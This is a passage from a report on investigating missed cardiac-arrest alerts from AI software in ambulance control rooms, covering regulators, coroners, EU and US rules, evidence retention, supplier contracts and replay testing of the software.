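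The MHRA mainly considers whether the device is acceptably safe for everyone who relies on it. It may decide that the software can stay in use and still not explain why one call handler carried on with the script. Commercial confidentiality can also prevent it from passing on what it learns. A trust that receives a letter saying "no device malfunction identified" should not assume that the software played no part, since software can work exactly as specified and still contribute to a death.

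### What HSSIB can do

HSSIB investigates risks to patients in NHS and independent healthcare in England, without assigning blame or liability. It began in 2017 as a branch of the NHS and became an independent body in October 2023. It then gained the power to make people and organisations cooperate, according to HSSIB's *HSIB legacy*. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents.

The law protects what witnesses tell HSSIB, an arrangement known as "safe space". HSSIB generally can't pass protected material to an employer, a regulator or a family, although the High Court can order disclosure. The law also limits the use of HSSIB's reports in legal proceedings. When an incident involves an AI alert, these protections may encourage witnesses to share facts they wouldn't put in a statement to the trust. For example, a call handler could admit that the whole shift closes alerts without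 reading them, or an engineer could say that the company knew the model performed poorly on calls made in a second language.

The drawback is that the family may never learn who said what. HSSIB also chooses only a few national topics to investigate, so the husband's case might be just one example in a report about AI in control rooms, possibly years later.

In August 2026, HSSIB announced an investigation into ambient voice technology, a type of AI that listens to speech. The investigation covers only adult hospital care, not ambulance control rooms. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports that adoption is accelerating while people don't fully understand the safety implications, and that earlier work has focused on efficiency. HSSIB also saw signs that routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are "not yet mature enough" to give confidence that anyone is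 spotting new risks.

HSSIB has not yet tested that last point, which comes from early intelligence and is a reason for the investigation. It will examine how the tools have harmed or could harm patients, and who believes they are accountable for safety, locally and nationally. It plans to report in summer 2027. Ambulance services may find the method as useful as the findings, because HSSIB is using an analysis framework designed for AI systems in general.

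### The abandoned merger with the CQC

For more than a year, HSSIB seemed unlikely to survive in its present form. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work to the CQC, the regulator that inspects care providers. Ministers included the transfer in the Health Bill they published in May 2026.

Ministers thought HSSIB was too isolated to have much effect. In the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), they argued that providers would take more notice of recommendations from their own regulator, the CQC, which could also learn from HSSIB's methods. They promised to keep the safe space and to wait until the CQC, whose troubles are well known, had improved. The health minister Karin Smyth told a Commons committee in July that patients and users had more than 70 channels for giving feedback, and that this fragmentation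 weakened the lessons of investigations.

Opponents doubted that staff would speak as freely to a body that could also prosecute their employer. They also asked who would investigate the CQC's own failures. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, gave evidence that a unit inside the CQC would find it very difficult to comment on how the CQC managed safety, according to TheyWorkForYou's record of the committee debate, *Clause 59* (2026). Healthcare Management's *Health risks patient safety bonfire Lib Dems claim* reports that the CQC itself had warned in May of a conflict of interest.

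The government's concern about impact was reasonable, because HSSIB can require a response to a recommendation but can't make anyone carry it out. For AI alerts, though, the conflict of interest looks like the more serious problem. Good investigators might well ask whether the CQC's inspectors had ever checked how trusts monitor such software, and a unit of the CQC would have struggled to examine that impartially.

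In October 2026 ministers dropped the plan. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reported the reversal, and on 22 October DHSC updated its fact sheet to reflect proposals "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation". The Bill is not yet law, and UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026), the official list of its papers, shows peers still tabling amendments for the committee stage in late November. Unless the proposals change again, call handlers who speak to HSSIB will be dealing with an organisation separate from the regulator.

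HSSIB and the CQC cover only England, so neither covers the UK work closest to live AI alerts, which has taken place in Scotland and Wales.

### The Care Quality Commission

The CQC can inspect an ambulance trust, demand its documents and prosecute it for unsafe care that causes avoidable harm. In a case about an AI alert, it would examine the trust's decisions, such as whether managers assessed the risks before they switched the tool on and whether anyone acted when call handlers complained about false alerts. The supplier is not a care provider, so the CQC would mostly be limited to the supplier data that the trust had obtained and kept.

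The CQC may run out of time to prosecute before that evidence arrives. It must start a prosecution within 12 months of having sufficient evidence and within three years of the offence. According to DHSC, the CQC's enforcement team needs at least nine months to investigate fully, so a case should reach the team within two years and three months of the incident. A trust may take six months to complete its own report, and a complicated inquest can take far longer. If the missing alert is discovered only at the inquest, little time may remain. The Bill as first published would extend the three-year limit to five years but keep the 12-month limit.

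### The coroner

A coroner in England and Wales investigates deaths that may be violent or unnatural, deaths of unknown cause, and deaths in custody. Most cardiac arrests result from natural disease, so a coroner would not automatically investigate the husband's death, but would do so if there were reason to suspect that a failure in his care contributed to it. Someone, perhaps his widow or the hospital doctor, has to raise that suspicion, and neither is likely to know about the software.

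At an inquest, the coroner can consider whether the delay contributed to the death, a question that a trust's learning response has to exclude. The usual test is whether it probably did. This requires medical evidence about this patient, including his heart rhythm when the crew arrived and how long he had gone without compressions. A software log might show that an alert should have appeared at 1 minute 10 seconds, but a cardiologist would have to say how the lost time affected him.

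The coroner can order people to give evidence or produce documents, and this power applies equally to software companies and trusts. Orders are much harder to enforce when the engineers and servers are in another country. The trust can help by obtaining the records early and telling the coroner that an AI tool was running, even if nobody has asked.

Coroners may not decide civil liability or name anyone as criminally liable. If they see a risk of further deaths, they must report it to whoever could reduce it, such as the supplier, the MHRA or NHS England. The recipient has 56 days to reply but doesn't have to do what the coroner suggests. These reports normally become public, so other ambulance services could learn of a product's weakness from them.

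Contact between coroners and the other bodies still depends a good deal on individual initiative. *The Health Bill* (Munt, 2026) lists an amendment that Munt sponsored as an MP. It would create a standard way for coroners and medical examiners, the senior doctors who check causes of death, to refer suspected failings to the police, the CQC and HSSIB.

In Scotland, which has no coroners, the procurator fiscal investigates sudden and unexplained deaths and may seek a fatal accident inquiry before a sheriff.

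### Professional regulators and the police

Professional regulators deal with named individuals. Paramedics, nurses and doctors are on statutory registers, but most of the call handlers who follow the script are not. A regulator might therefore investigate the paramedic who supervised the shift, or the clinical safety officer who approved the tool, while only the employer could take action against the call handler who dismissed the alert. Either investigation would assess whether someone's conduct fell short of a professional standard, and a trust shouldn't treat the finding as an explanation of the incident.

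The police would rarely be involved, because they would need grounds to suspect a crime such as gross negligence manslaughter, or perhaps deliberate falsification of records. With a court's authority, they can seize devices and data that nobody else could obtain. They may also ask the trust to postpone interviews to avoid prejudicing the case, and people's memories will have faded by the time the trust can resume. The trust should ask the police at the start whether the supplier can preserve the software's records in the meantime.

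### How a case can fall between them

Suppose the widow complains, the coroner opens an investigation and the trust asks the supplier for help. The supplier finds that the model's score fell just short of the alert threshold, and reports no malfunction. The MHRA has two similar reports from elsewhere and sees no clear trend. The CQC notes that the trust had a safety case for the software. The coroner hears evidence about the dispatch delay, but not about why the call handler had come to rely on the tool. All four could do their jobs properly and still miss the main lesson, which might be that the threshold had been raised after complaints about false alerts and nobody had told the control room.

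The first weakness is that nearly every route depends on somebody noticing that software was involved. Regular checks of the software's performance would help, because they could reveal a run of missed cardiac arrests that no individual report had linked to the software.

Even when everyone agrees that the software matters, the supplier, the trust and the regulator each have only part of the record, and confidentiality and fear of legal action give all of them reasons not to share it. The skills needed are also split between professions. An engineer may not understand a triage protocol, and few ambulance investigators can judge whether a test of the model was fair.

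Finally, the supplier might have to lower the threshold, the trust to retrain staff and the MHRA to warn other services. They could easily all make their own changes without anyone checking whether call handlers now recognise more arrests. The trust is probably best placed to check, since it can compare calls with crew findings each month, but it can't see whether other services have the same problem.

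### What the National Commission recommended

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission's main conclusion is that regulation should be more proportionate, follow a product throughout its life and cover the whole system around it. Existing approaches mostly suited products that stay the same and that a regulator can assess once, but AI products may change quickly and perform differently from place to place.

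On surveillance and reporting, the RCR, the professional body for radiologists, highlights continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), Benneyworth welcomed a further recommendation that the MHRA should advise manufacturers on human factors when designing and testing AI devices. She also called for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns.

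These proposals fit the problems with AI alerts fairly well. A trust could learn from public safety information that another service had seen the same fault. At present it may find out only through personal contacts. Continuous monitoring could catch a model that gets worse after an update, but doing it properly would be expensive because someone must match each call to what the crew found, including the great majority of calls with no alert. The Commission's minutes record a discussion of providers' digital infrastructure and leadership, so its members knew that some trusts would struggle with monitoring.

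The Commission can only advise. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) said when it published its recommendations that a cross-government response would follow separately. Meanwhile, the device rules of June 2025 remain the basis for reporting.

### The European Union, Denmark and Sweden

The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This last rule could matter more than the deadlines when a supplier can update its listening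 software overnight.

Many AI alerts will also be medical devices. Deaths and injuries involving these go through the EU's device reporting system, which has similar time limits, and the AI Act's own reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If an emergency-call tool is not a device, the AI Act's full duty applies. The Act therefore covers tools that influence triage but whose stated purpose is not medical, a case that British device law leaves open. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while the device rules also cover events that could have caused harm.

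These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for systems on this list. Anyone investigating a European incident from the second half of 2026 first has to check which start date applies.

Patient-safety reporting in the Nordic countries is separate from all this. Danish law requires health professionals to report adverse events to a national system designed for learning, and it protects them from disciplinary action as a result of the report. Sweden's lex Maria rule requires care providers to investigate events that caused or could have caused serious harm and report them to the national inspectorate. Both cover emergency calls, and nobody first has to decide whether the software is a device. But as in England, the report will mention the software only if the person writing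 it knows the software was running.

### The United States

American rules give manufacturers longer to report device problems, but they also require some organisations that use the device to report. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again, and five working days if it must act to prevent a serious risk to the public. Hospitals and certain other facilities, including ambulance providers and rescue services, must report a device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. A separate 911 call centre that only answers and transfers calls may not count as one of these facilities, even though the AI alert appears there.

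The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database, so an investigator can look for similar failures elsewhere without asking the supplier. The reports vary in quality, and they don't establish that a device caused the harm or how often it fails. As in Britain, all of this applies only if the software counts as a medical device, and it is debatable whether Seattle's prompts do.

The United States has no national body like HSSIB that investigates healthcare risks across suppliers, providers and regulators. Local health departments, state regulators and the courts each look at part of a case, and a family may have to sue before anyone outside the company sees the software's records.

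## What evidence has to be kept?

An investigator who has only the telephone recording of a missed cardiac arrest can't tell why no AI alert appeared. If the call handler in the invented call about the snoring husband saw no alert, the link between the telephone system and the software may have dropped for a few seconds just as the wife said "snoring". The speech recogniser may have transcribed the word as "storing". The model may have processed the conversation well but given it a score of 0.74, below the alert threshold of 0.80. Or the software may have issued an alert that the screen never displayed. The recording would sound the same in all four cases, but each failure needs a different remedy.

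### The records and what each one settles

| Record | Question it answers | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Call audio as the software received it | Did the software get the whole call, clearly enough to analyse? | Supplier |
| Transcript the software produced | Did it mishear the caller? | Supplier |
| Model scores throughout the call | How close did the model come to an alert, and when? | Supplier |
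| Alert threshold at the time | Would another setting have produced an alert? | Supplier and trust |
| Model and software version | Which product handled this call, and which one should a replay use? | Supplier |
| Whether and when the alert appeared on screen, and for how long | Could the call handler have seen it? | Supplier or trust |
| The call handler's clicks and protocol answers | What did the call handler do, and what did the script require next? | Trust |
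| Staffing and workload | How much pressure was the call handler under? | Trust |
| Recent updates and outages | Had anything changed or stopped working shortly before? | Supplier and trust |

The trust's own recording can't replace the audio that the software received, because the software may have been working from a compressed copy or one that began several seconds late. If the trust's recording is clear and the software's copy is not, the fault probably lies in the connection between them, which may be the trust's own equipment. Similarly, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) suggests that robots that obey spoken commands should ideally record both the raw audio and the text from the speech recogniser, so that investigators can compare the two.

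The scores matter most when there was no alert, because the software may have left no other record of how it assessed the call. The highest score alone isn't enough, because investigators also need to see when the score changed. A score that stayed at 0.74 from the first minute suggests that the model had the relevant facts but gave them too little weight. If the score rose to 0.79 only when the caller mentioned her husband's blue lips, the timing of the call handler's questions may have mattered too.

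A supplier may update the speech recogniser, the model or the settings separately, so a single version number can mislead, and the log should identify the version of each. It should also record separately whether the software sent an alert and whether the screen displayed it, because another window may have covered it.

Investigators need the crew's notes and the heart trace from their defibrillator to establish that the husband was in cardiac arrest, because none of the other records does.

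### Why the clocks must agree

The records come from at least three systems (the telephone recorder, the call-handling system and the AI software), and each may have its own clock. A small difference between the clocks can make events appear in reverse order.

Suppose the AI software's clock is running 20 seconds slow, so its log records an alert at 14:03:10 that really appeared at 14:03:30. The call-handling system shows the call handler opening the CPR instructions at 14:03:22. The call handler had recognised the arrest and acted eight seconds before the alert appeared, but the uncorrected times make it look as though the alert prompted the call handler to act 12 seconds later.

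The same offset could lead investigators to blame a call handler unfairly. If the click at 14:03:22 had moved the script on to the husband's medical history, the uncorrected logs would make it look as if the call handler had ignored a warning, when the warning had not yet appeared.

Investigators can measure the offset between the two systems' clocks if both recorded the same event, such as the end of the call. They should also check a second event, because clocks drift and some gaps are processing delays. For example, a transcript may timestamp a word when the software finished recognising it, a second or two after the caller said it.

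It is better to prevent clock differences by setting every system to the same time source and checking the clocks regularly. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for recorders in robots that interact with people. Each entry about the robot's operation includes both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case they differ. An AI alert log could also include the call-handling system's time alongside its own.

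### What disappears, and how soon

Many recorders save space by writing over their oldest entries. An aircraft's flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield and colleagues. A supplier's servers have far more room, but the supplier may still delete detailed logs on a schedule. If the supplier keeps model scores for 30 days and reviewers first ask about the software 40 days after the incident, the scores they need will already have been deleted.

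An update can also destroy evidence. If the supplier replaces the model without keeping the old version, investigators can't replay the call on the software that handled it. This can happen with good intentions, such as when an engineer hears about a death and corrects the fault that evening.

Privacy rules require organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The trust's recording is unlikely to be deleted soon. *Appendix II*, the NHS retention schedule for telephone records, sets a period of six years from the date of the call for recordings that may be needed in a negligence claim or other legal case, followed by review and destruction. The supplier may delete its copy much sooner. The Scottish Ambulance Service, for example, told the public that the call audio it transferred to Corti would be deleted after the four-month pilot. A service with live alerts would need to exempt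 calls under investigation from this kind of deletion.

Someone on every shift should have the authority to order a hold on evidence. That person would tell the supplier to stop deleting records of the call and to preserve the software's current version and settings. The trust would then export its own logs and note any recent updates. It shouldn't wait until it suspects the software, because a hold takes little effort and is easy to lift.

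The trust should also be able to show that nobody has altered the files. Winfield and colleagues add a checksum to each record, which is a short code calculated from the record's contents. If the contents change, the code will normally no longer match. Their draft specifies a simple type of checksum that would reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate tampering. If the trust and supplier might end up in dispute, a cryptographic checksum would be better, with a copy that the supplier can't edit.

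### Getting access to call audio in Wales

Even when the records exist, sharing them lawfully can be difficult. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) describes how the Welsh ASSIST project tried to give Corti access to the recorded 999 calls it needed. The ambulance service already recorded and audited its calls, but negotiations over access went on for more than 18 months, and questions about sharing them took up most of the two-year project.

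Consent was one obstacle. NHS staff can usually rely on implied consent to share information for a patient's direct care, because patients expect the people treating them to see it. Testing software for safety didn't seem to count as direct care. The team also decided not to ask callers for explicit consent, because that would have meant contacting them about a very distressing call.

Anonymising the calls didn't solve the problem either. A voice can identify someone even after names and addresses are removed, and it can reveal age, origins and health. The early agreements with Corti had assumed anonymised data, so the parties had to reconsider them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and other advisers discussed the case informally, but gave no formal advice beyond recognising that it didn't fit easily within existing guidelines.

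The ambulance service also had to complete a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks of using personal data. Its staff needed Corti's technical knowledge to finish it, but Corti couldn't discuss the details until confidentiality agreements were in place. One proposal was to keep the recordings where they were and install the software on the ambulance service's own systems. Corti had doubts about running a local copy separate from its development platform. Rees and colleagues don't report that Corti received any recordings.

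An incident investigation should be easier because it needs only one recording, not many, and its purpose is more obvious. But the voice is just as identifiable, and an investigation isn't clearly direct care either. The Welsh negotiations also took more than three times the six-month limit for a learning response.

Scotland's pilot shows that a service can share call audio with a supplier, but the Scottish Ambulance Service promised that nobody outside the service would access what callers said. After an incident, the supplier's engineer or an independent specialist may have to listen to the call, so a service with live alerts should tell the public this in advance.

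### What the contract must secure

A trust should negotiate access to logs before it signs the supplier's contract, when it has the most bargaining power. The contract should require the supplier to provide complete logs for any call the trust names, including calls with no alert, within a few working days and in a format that an outside specialist can read.

A year seems a sensible minimum for keeping detailed logs of every call, because a trust may discover missed cases only when it compares months of calls with crew records. If a call is under investigation, the supplier should keep everything related to it until the trust agrees that it can be deleted.

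The supplier should also keep an unaltered, working copy of each version that has handled live calls, with its settings. This may be the hardest promise to fulfil. Corti's doubts about a separate local copy suggest that such software can depend heavily on the platform around it, and an old version may stop working when the platform changes. Before launch, the trust could ask the supplier to show that it can run a recorded call through a superseded version. The supplier should also notify the trust of every update. After a serious incident, it should make no changes without the trust's agreement, except for an urgent safety fix, and should preserve the old version before any change.

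Finally, the contract should require the supplier to cooperate with investigations. The trust needs a named engineer, a deadline for answers and the right to have its own specialist watch a replay. The supplier's duties should continue even if the trust changes supplier, and a third party could hold copies of the software in case the supplier fails.

The contract must also specify who controls the data. In the Welsh plan, the ambulance service would have been the controller, the organisation that decides why and how others may use personal data. Rees and colleagues saw a risk that this would shift the burden of proving the software safe from the developer to the ambulance service. A contract can avoid this by treating control of the data and responsibility for safety separately.

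### A flight recorder for AI

Some researchers want recording to be a standard part of the product, so that investigators don't depend on what each customer negotiated. Airlines began fitting flight data recorders to larger aircraft in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box because they considered it unethical to operate a robot without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports the proposal and argues that it needs an industry standard, as in aviation.

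The recorder would store what the robot sensed, decided and did, ideally with the reasons for each decision. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional accident. Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home, and her robot fails to raise the alarm. Neither Rose nor the neighbour who finds her can recall where the robot was. The recorder's data show that the robot had been losing its connection to the sensors in her home and had repeatedly asked aloud for help. But the investigators learn only from the cleaner that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its own sensors. A fictional case can show how an investigation might work, but it can't prove that recorders improve one. The researchers planned to test the approach with staged accidents.

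Applying the idea to AI alerts would mean collecting most of the records in the table automatically and in one place. A recorder could comply with the 2022 draft standard and still omit most of what an investigator would want, because the draft requires the robot's name and manufacturer but makes its version number, microphone audio and decisions optional. The draft sensibly allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's work. A recorder in a control room should likewise be unable to delay an alert.

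The recorder would hold intimate details of people's emergencies, so callers' privacy is a concern. Ambulance services already record these calls, however, and model scores add little personal information. Transcripts are more sensitive because anyone with access can search them. A service could restrict access to transcripts and delete routine ones early, while keeping those it needs for an investigation.

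The logs cost less to keep than the frozen versions. If the software scores a five-minute call once a second, it produces 300 numbers, which take up far less space than the audio. Keeping old versions in working order takes engineers' time, and suppliers will presumably charge the ambulance service for it.

The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a recorder that captures the operator's behaviour as well as the system's. In a control room, a manager could use that data to rank call handlers by how often they dismiss alerts, and they might then follow alerts they should question. Winfield and colleagues explain that in aviation, investigators may use what they collect after a major accident only for safety, and airlines commonly keep their safety teams separate from line management. An ambulance trust could also limit its data to safety use and agree this rule with staff representatives.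 It couldn't promise complete protection, because a coroner or court may still demand the logs. The logs can also help a call handler by proving that no alert appeared.

Investigators rarely need the model's code or training data, and the scores from one call reveal little about how the model works. Suppliers may still object that the logs would expose trade secrets. Scores from thousands of calls might help a competitor imitate the model, so a supplier can reasonably insist on confidentiality and on running replays on its own equipment, but the trust's specialist should be able to watch and choose the tests.

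### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. But the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The supplier of an emergency-call tool could perhaps argue that it complies by logging every alert but not the scores that fell below the threshold, in which case the log might contain nothing useful about a case the tool missed.

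The EU AI Act requires the supplier to keep logs for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Data protection law may change that period, and each party has to keep only the logs it controls. An ambulance service whose software runs on the supplier's servers may control very few of them. Six months is also short, and a British trust that adopted it as a standard could lose the logs five and a half years before the telephone recording.

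The organisation using the system must also tell its workers and their representatives before introducing it. If the organisation identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the supplier first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Early notice gives the supplier a chance to preserve its records, but the supplier also has the most to lose and hears before the regulator.

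These duties don't apply yet. The Commission's proposed postponement became law in July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Suppliers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date, without extra obligations, until they significantly change its design. Some existing emergency-call tools could therefore remain outside the rules for some time.

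Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a tool that is both a medical device and on the high-risk list has to meet both sets of rules. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the draft excludes tools that only transcribe emergency calls. If a system both transcribes and classifies calls, the whole system may count as high-risk, and the logging duty would then cover the speech recogniser too.

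The UK appears to have no equivalent law on AI logs. NHS England's *Call Recording and Audit*, a specification for 999 systems, requires systems to record both sides of a call automatically, with the date and time. That rule and the six-year retention period concern telephone recordings, so a trust can't rely on them to preserve model scores or a record of what appeared on screen. UK data protection law sets no fixed period for such logs, but it requires organisations to justify how long they keep personal data. The trust needs to decide how long to keep the logs, record its reasons and write that period into the contract.

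### What no log can recover

Complete logs might show that the alert appeared at 1 minute 10 seconds and that the call handler closed it four seconds later, but they would not show why. The call handler may have read the alert and disagreed with it, closed it out of habit or clicked in the wrong place. Eye-tracking equipment could show where the call handler was looking, but not whether they had taken in the words, and it would intrude considerably on privacy.

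The audio records what came down the telephone line, which may differ from what the call handler heard through a headset while a colleague was speaking nearby. When no alert appears, the logs can't show whether the call handler took its absence as a sign that the patient was breathing, or had forgotten the software was running.

In the fictional accident, the recorder stored the robot's requests for help, but the investigators had to infer that Rose probably hadn't understood them. A call handler can at least describe what they noticed and believed, if someone interviews them before they forget or before reading the logs changes what they remember.

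## How can investigators tell whether the alert failed?

Suppose the trust has obtained the records for the invented call about the snoring husband. They show that he was in cardiac arrest, that no alert appeared, and that the model's score peaked at 0.74, below the alert threshold of 0.80. There are three possible explanations for why the software didn't help him.

The software may have malfunctioned, meaning that it did not do what its maker built it to do. For example, it may have lost 20 seconds of audio or loaded an old settings file after a restart. The supplier then needs to repair the fault. Another possibility is an expected error, in which the software worked as specified but missed the case, as it does with a known share of arrests. Nothing needs repairing, but the trust has to make sure that call handlers don't rely on the tool to catch every arrest. The specification may also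 have been too weak for the use. If the supplier promised to detect 85% of arrests by the end of the call, an alert in the fifth minute would meet the specification but help the patient very little. The trust then needs a better specification or a different tool.

### Why one missed case proves so little

A missed arrest looks the same in all three situations. Say the software normally detects 84 of every 100 arrests, and the trust fears that an update has cut this to 74. The software would have had a 16% chance of missing the husband's arrest if the update did no harm and a 26% chance if it made the software worse, so the miss is only about 1.6 times as likely in the second case. Investigators who had put the chance that the update made the software worse at 10% should now put that at about 15%. A second, unrelated miss would raise it to about 23%.

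Investigators can sometimes prove a malfunction from the records of a single call, because a dropped connection or a wrong settings file leaves a trace. But they need results from many other calls, and the document in which the supplier set out what the tool would do, to tell an expected error from a weak specification. They should ask for the document before they test anything, since people tend to read a specification more generously once they know the result. If the supplier promised only "high accuracy", nobody can show that the software fell short of it, and investigators can report the vagueness as a finding.

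### Replaying the call

The most direct test is a replay, using the audio that the software received and running at the speed of the original call.

If the replay gives 0.74 again, a passing fault such as an overloaded server becomes unlikely. A lasting fault, such as a bug or a wrong setting, is still possible because it would produce the same score each time. If the replay gives 0.86 and an alert, investigators should first replay several other calls from the same shift whose live scores are on file. If those scores don't match either, the fault is probably in the replay. If they do match, something was different on the day, and investigators should check the live server's load, the connection, and whether the log records the right version.

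Some software gives a slightly different result each time it processes the same recording. It may cut the audio at different points, or use a generative language model that picks its words partly at random. One replay is therefore not enough. Even 20 runs without an alert are compatible with a chance of up to about 14% that the next run would produce one. If 12 of 40 runs produce an alert, the husband's call was borderline and he was unlucky, and the report should give the figure of 12 in 40 rather than the result of one selected run. The investigators should then check whether the specification allowed for that much variation, which call handlers are unlikely to expect.

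### Finding the stage that failed

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Copenhagen software first transcribes the call, then classifies the text. With a design like this, an investigator can give each stage a better input and see whether the score recovers.

| Stage | Test | Result that points to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Audio capture | Replay the trust's own clear recording instead of the copy the software received | The alert appears only with the trust's recording |
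| Speech recognition | Give the classifier a transcript that a person has corrected | The score now passes the threshold |
| Classification | Give the classifier the same corrected transcript | The score stays low although every word is right |
| Threshold | Compare the score with those of confirmed arrests and of ordinary calls | The score is typical of an arrest but falls below the setting |
| Display | Send a test alert to the same workstation with the same windows open | The log records an alert that nobody can see |

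More than one stage may have contributed to the failure. Correcting "storing" to "snoring" might raise the score from 0.74 to 0.77, using the clearer recording might raise it to 0.78, and doing both might raise it to 0.82. In that case, neither fault alone would explain the missing alert, and the report should say so. Investigators can't run the middle tests on software that scores the sound without producing a transcript, which is a drawback to consider before buying it.

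Investigators have particular reason to suspect speech recognition. Researchers measure its errors by word error rate, the number of words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies, reports rates from 16% to 60%. Researchers achieved the lowest rate on simulated French calls, using a recogniser they had adapted to that kind of conversation. Whisper, a widely used general-purpose recogniser, had a rate of 36% on the same calls.

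However, *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 recognisers on 480 recordings modelled on conversations between bystanders and emergency staff, and two versions of Whisper made the fewest errors. The results also varied with the microphone. A supplier's error rate from another setting is therefore a poor guide to how accurately the recogniser transcribes a frightened caller on a mobile phone.

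The error rate also counts all words equally. *EgoEMS* (2025) tested four speech recognisers on ten samples of ambulance crews talking at the scene. It found an error rate of 31% for the best one and judged the output reliable. That judgement may be fair for someone who wants the gist of a conversation, but a transcript could be 99% correct and still miss "snoring", the only word in the husband's call that mattered much.

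### Comparing it with similar calls

If the corrected transcript still gets a low score, investigators need to know whether the model usually fails on calls like this one. They should collect calls with similar descriptions of the patient, including both cardiac arrests and non-arrests, and choose them before seeing the scores. If the model gave an alert in nine of ten arrests where the caller described snoring, the husband's call was unusual, and a fault specific to that call becomes more likely. If it missed seven of the ten, the model has a general weakness that puts other patients at risk.

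Finding enough such calls is hard. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest*, a 2025 study, examined 375 calls that an ambulance service had dispatched as cardiac arrests, and listed how callers described the patient's breathing. Callers mentioned snoring in only six, of which five were real arrests. With so few calls, the true share of arrests could be anywhere between 36% and nearly 100%. A search for "snoring" alone would also miss the many callers who describe the same thing in other words. In the same study, 32 callers said that the patient was breathing, and 22 of those patients were in cardiac arrest. The study covered only calls already treated as arrests, so an investigator would also have to search for calls in which nobody recognised the arrest.

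The Copenhagen service has published the most useful account of what missed cases have in common. For *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), trained auditors listened to the calls that the model got wrong in live use between September 2018 and December 2019. In 31% of the missed arrests the caller described a completely different condition, in 28% the caller reported that the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. The husband's call would fit among these cases, which makes an expected error more plausible but doesn't prove one.

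### Checking language, accent, age and line quality

The 23% is the share of missed arrests that involved a language barrier. To learn whether language barriers make a miss more likely, an investigator also needs to know how often they appear among the arrests that the model detected. The investigator can then compare the model's sensitivity (the share of real arrests that it detects) for callers with and without a language barrier. The same comparison is worth making for call handlers, who have similar trouble. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), an evidence summary from an international resuscitation body, includes research in which call handlers took longer to recognise an arrest when there was a language barrier.

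Lee and colleagues also say that dialect, distress, background noise, speech impairment, and the caller's age could affect the software. They found that studies reported callers' languages and backgrounds incompletely, so a trust often can't look up how a model performs for a particular group. EMS1 reports that Seattle's fire department began live use without addressing the 2019 memo's warning about accents.

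A local check can easily include too few calls to give a precise result. Suppose a service handles 900 cardiac arrests a year and 5% of them, or 45 calls, involve a language barrier. A measured sensitivity of 84% on those calls could be wrong by about 11 percentage points in either direction. To get more test data, the service could have several people read the same transcripts aloud in different accents, or add noise and compression to clear recordings until the score drops. These tests isolate one factor at a time, but people reading from a script don't sound like distressed callers.

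Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain*, discuss the Copenhagen software and suggest that if a tool can't be made to handle every dialect, it should at least detect speech it doesn't understand well, make no prediction and tell the call handler. It would be sensible to include this in a specification. Without it, a call handler looking at an empty screen can't tell whether the software found nothing worrying or couldn't understand the caller's speech.

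### What the accuracy studies found

To judge whether a miss was an expected error, investigators need to know how many misses to expect. In the earliest large study, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (2019), Blomberg, Folke and colleagues ran Corti's software on recordings of 108,607 calls made to Copenhagen's emergency medical line in 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests that could be analysed. They trained and tested the model on different parts of the recordings in rotation, so they never tested it on a call it had been trained on.

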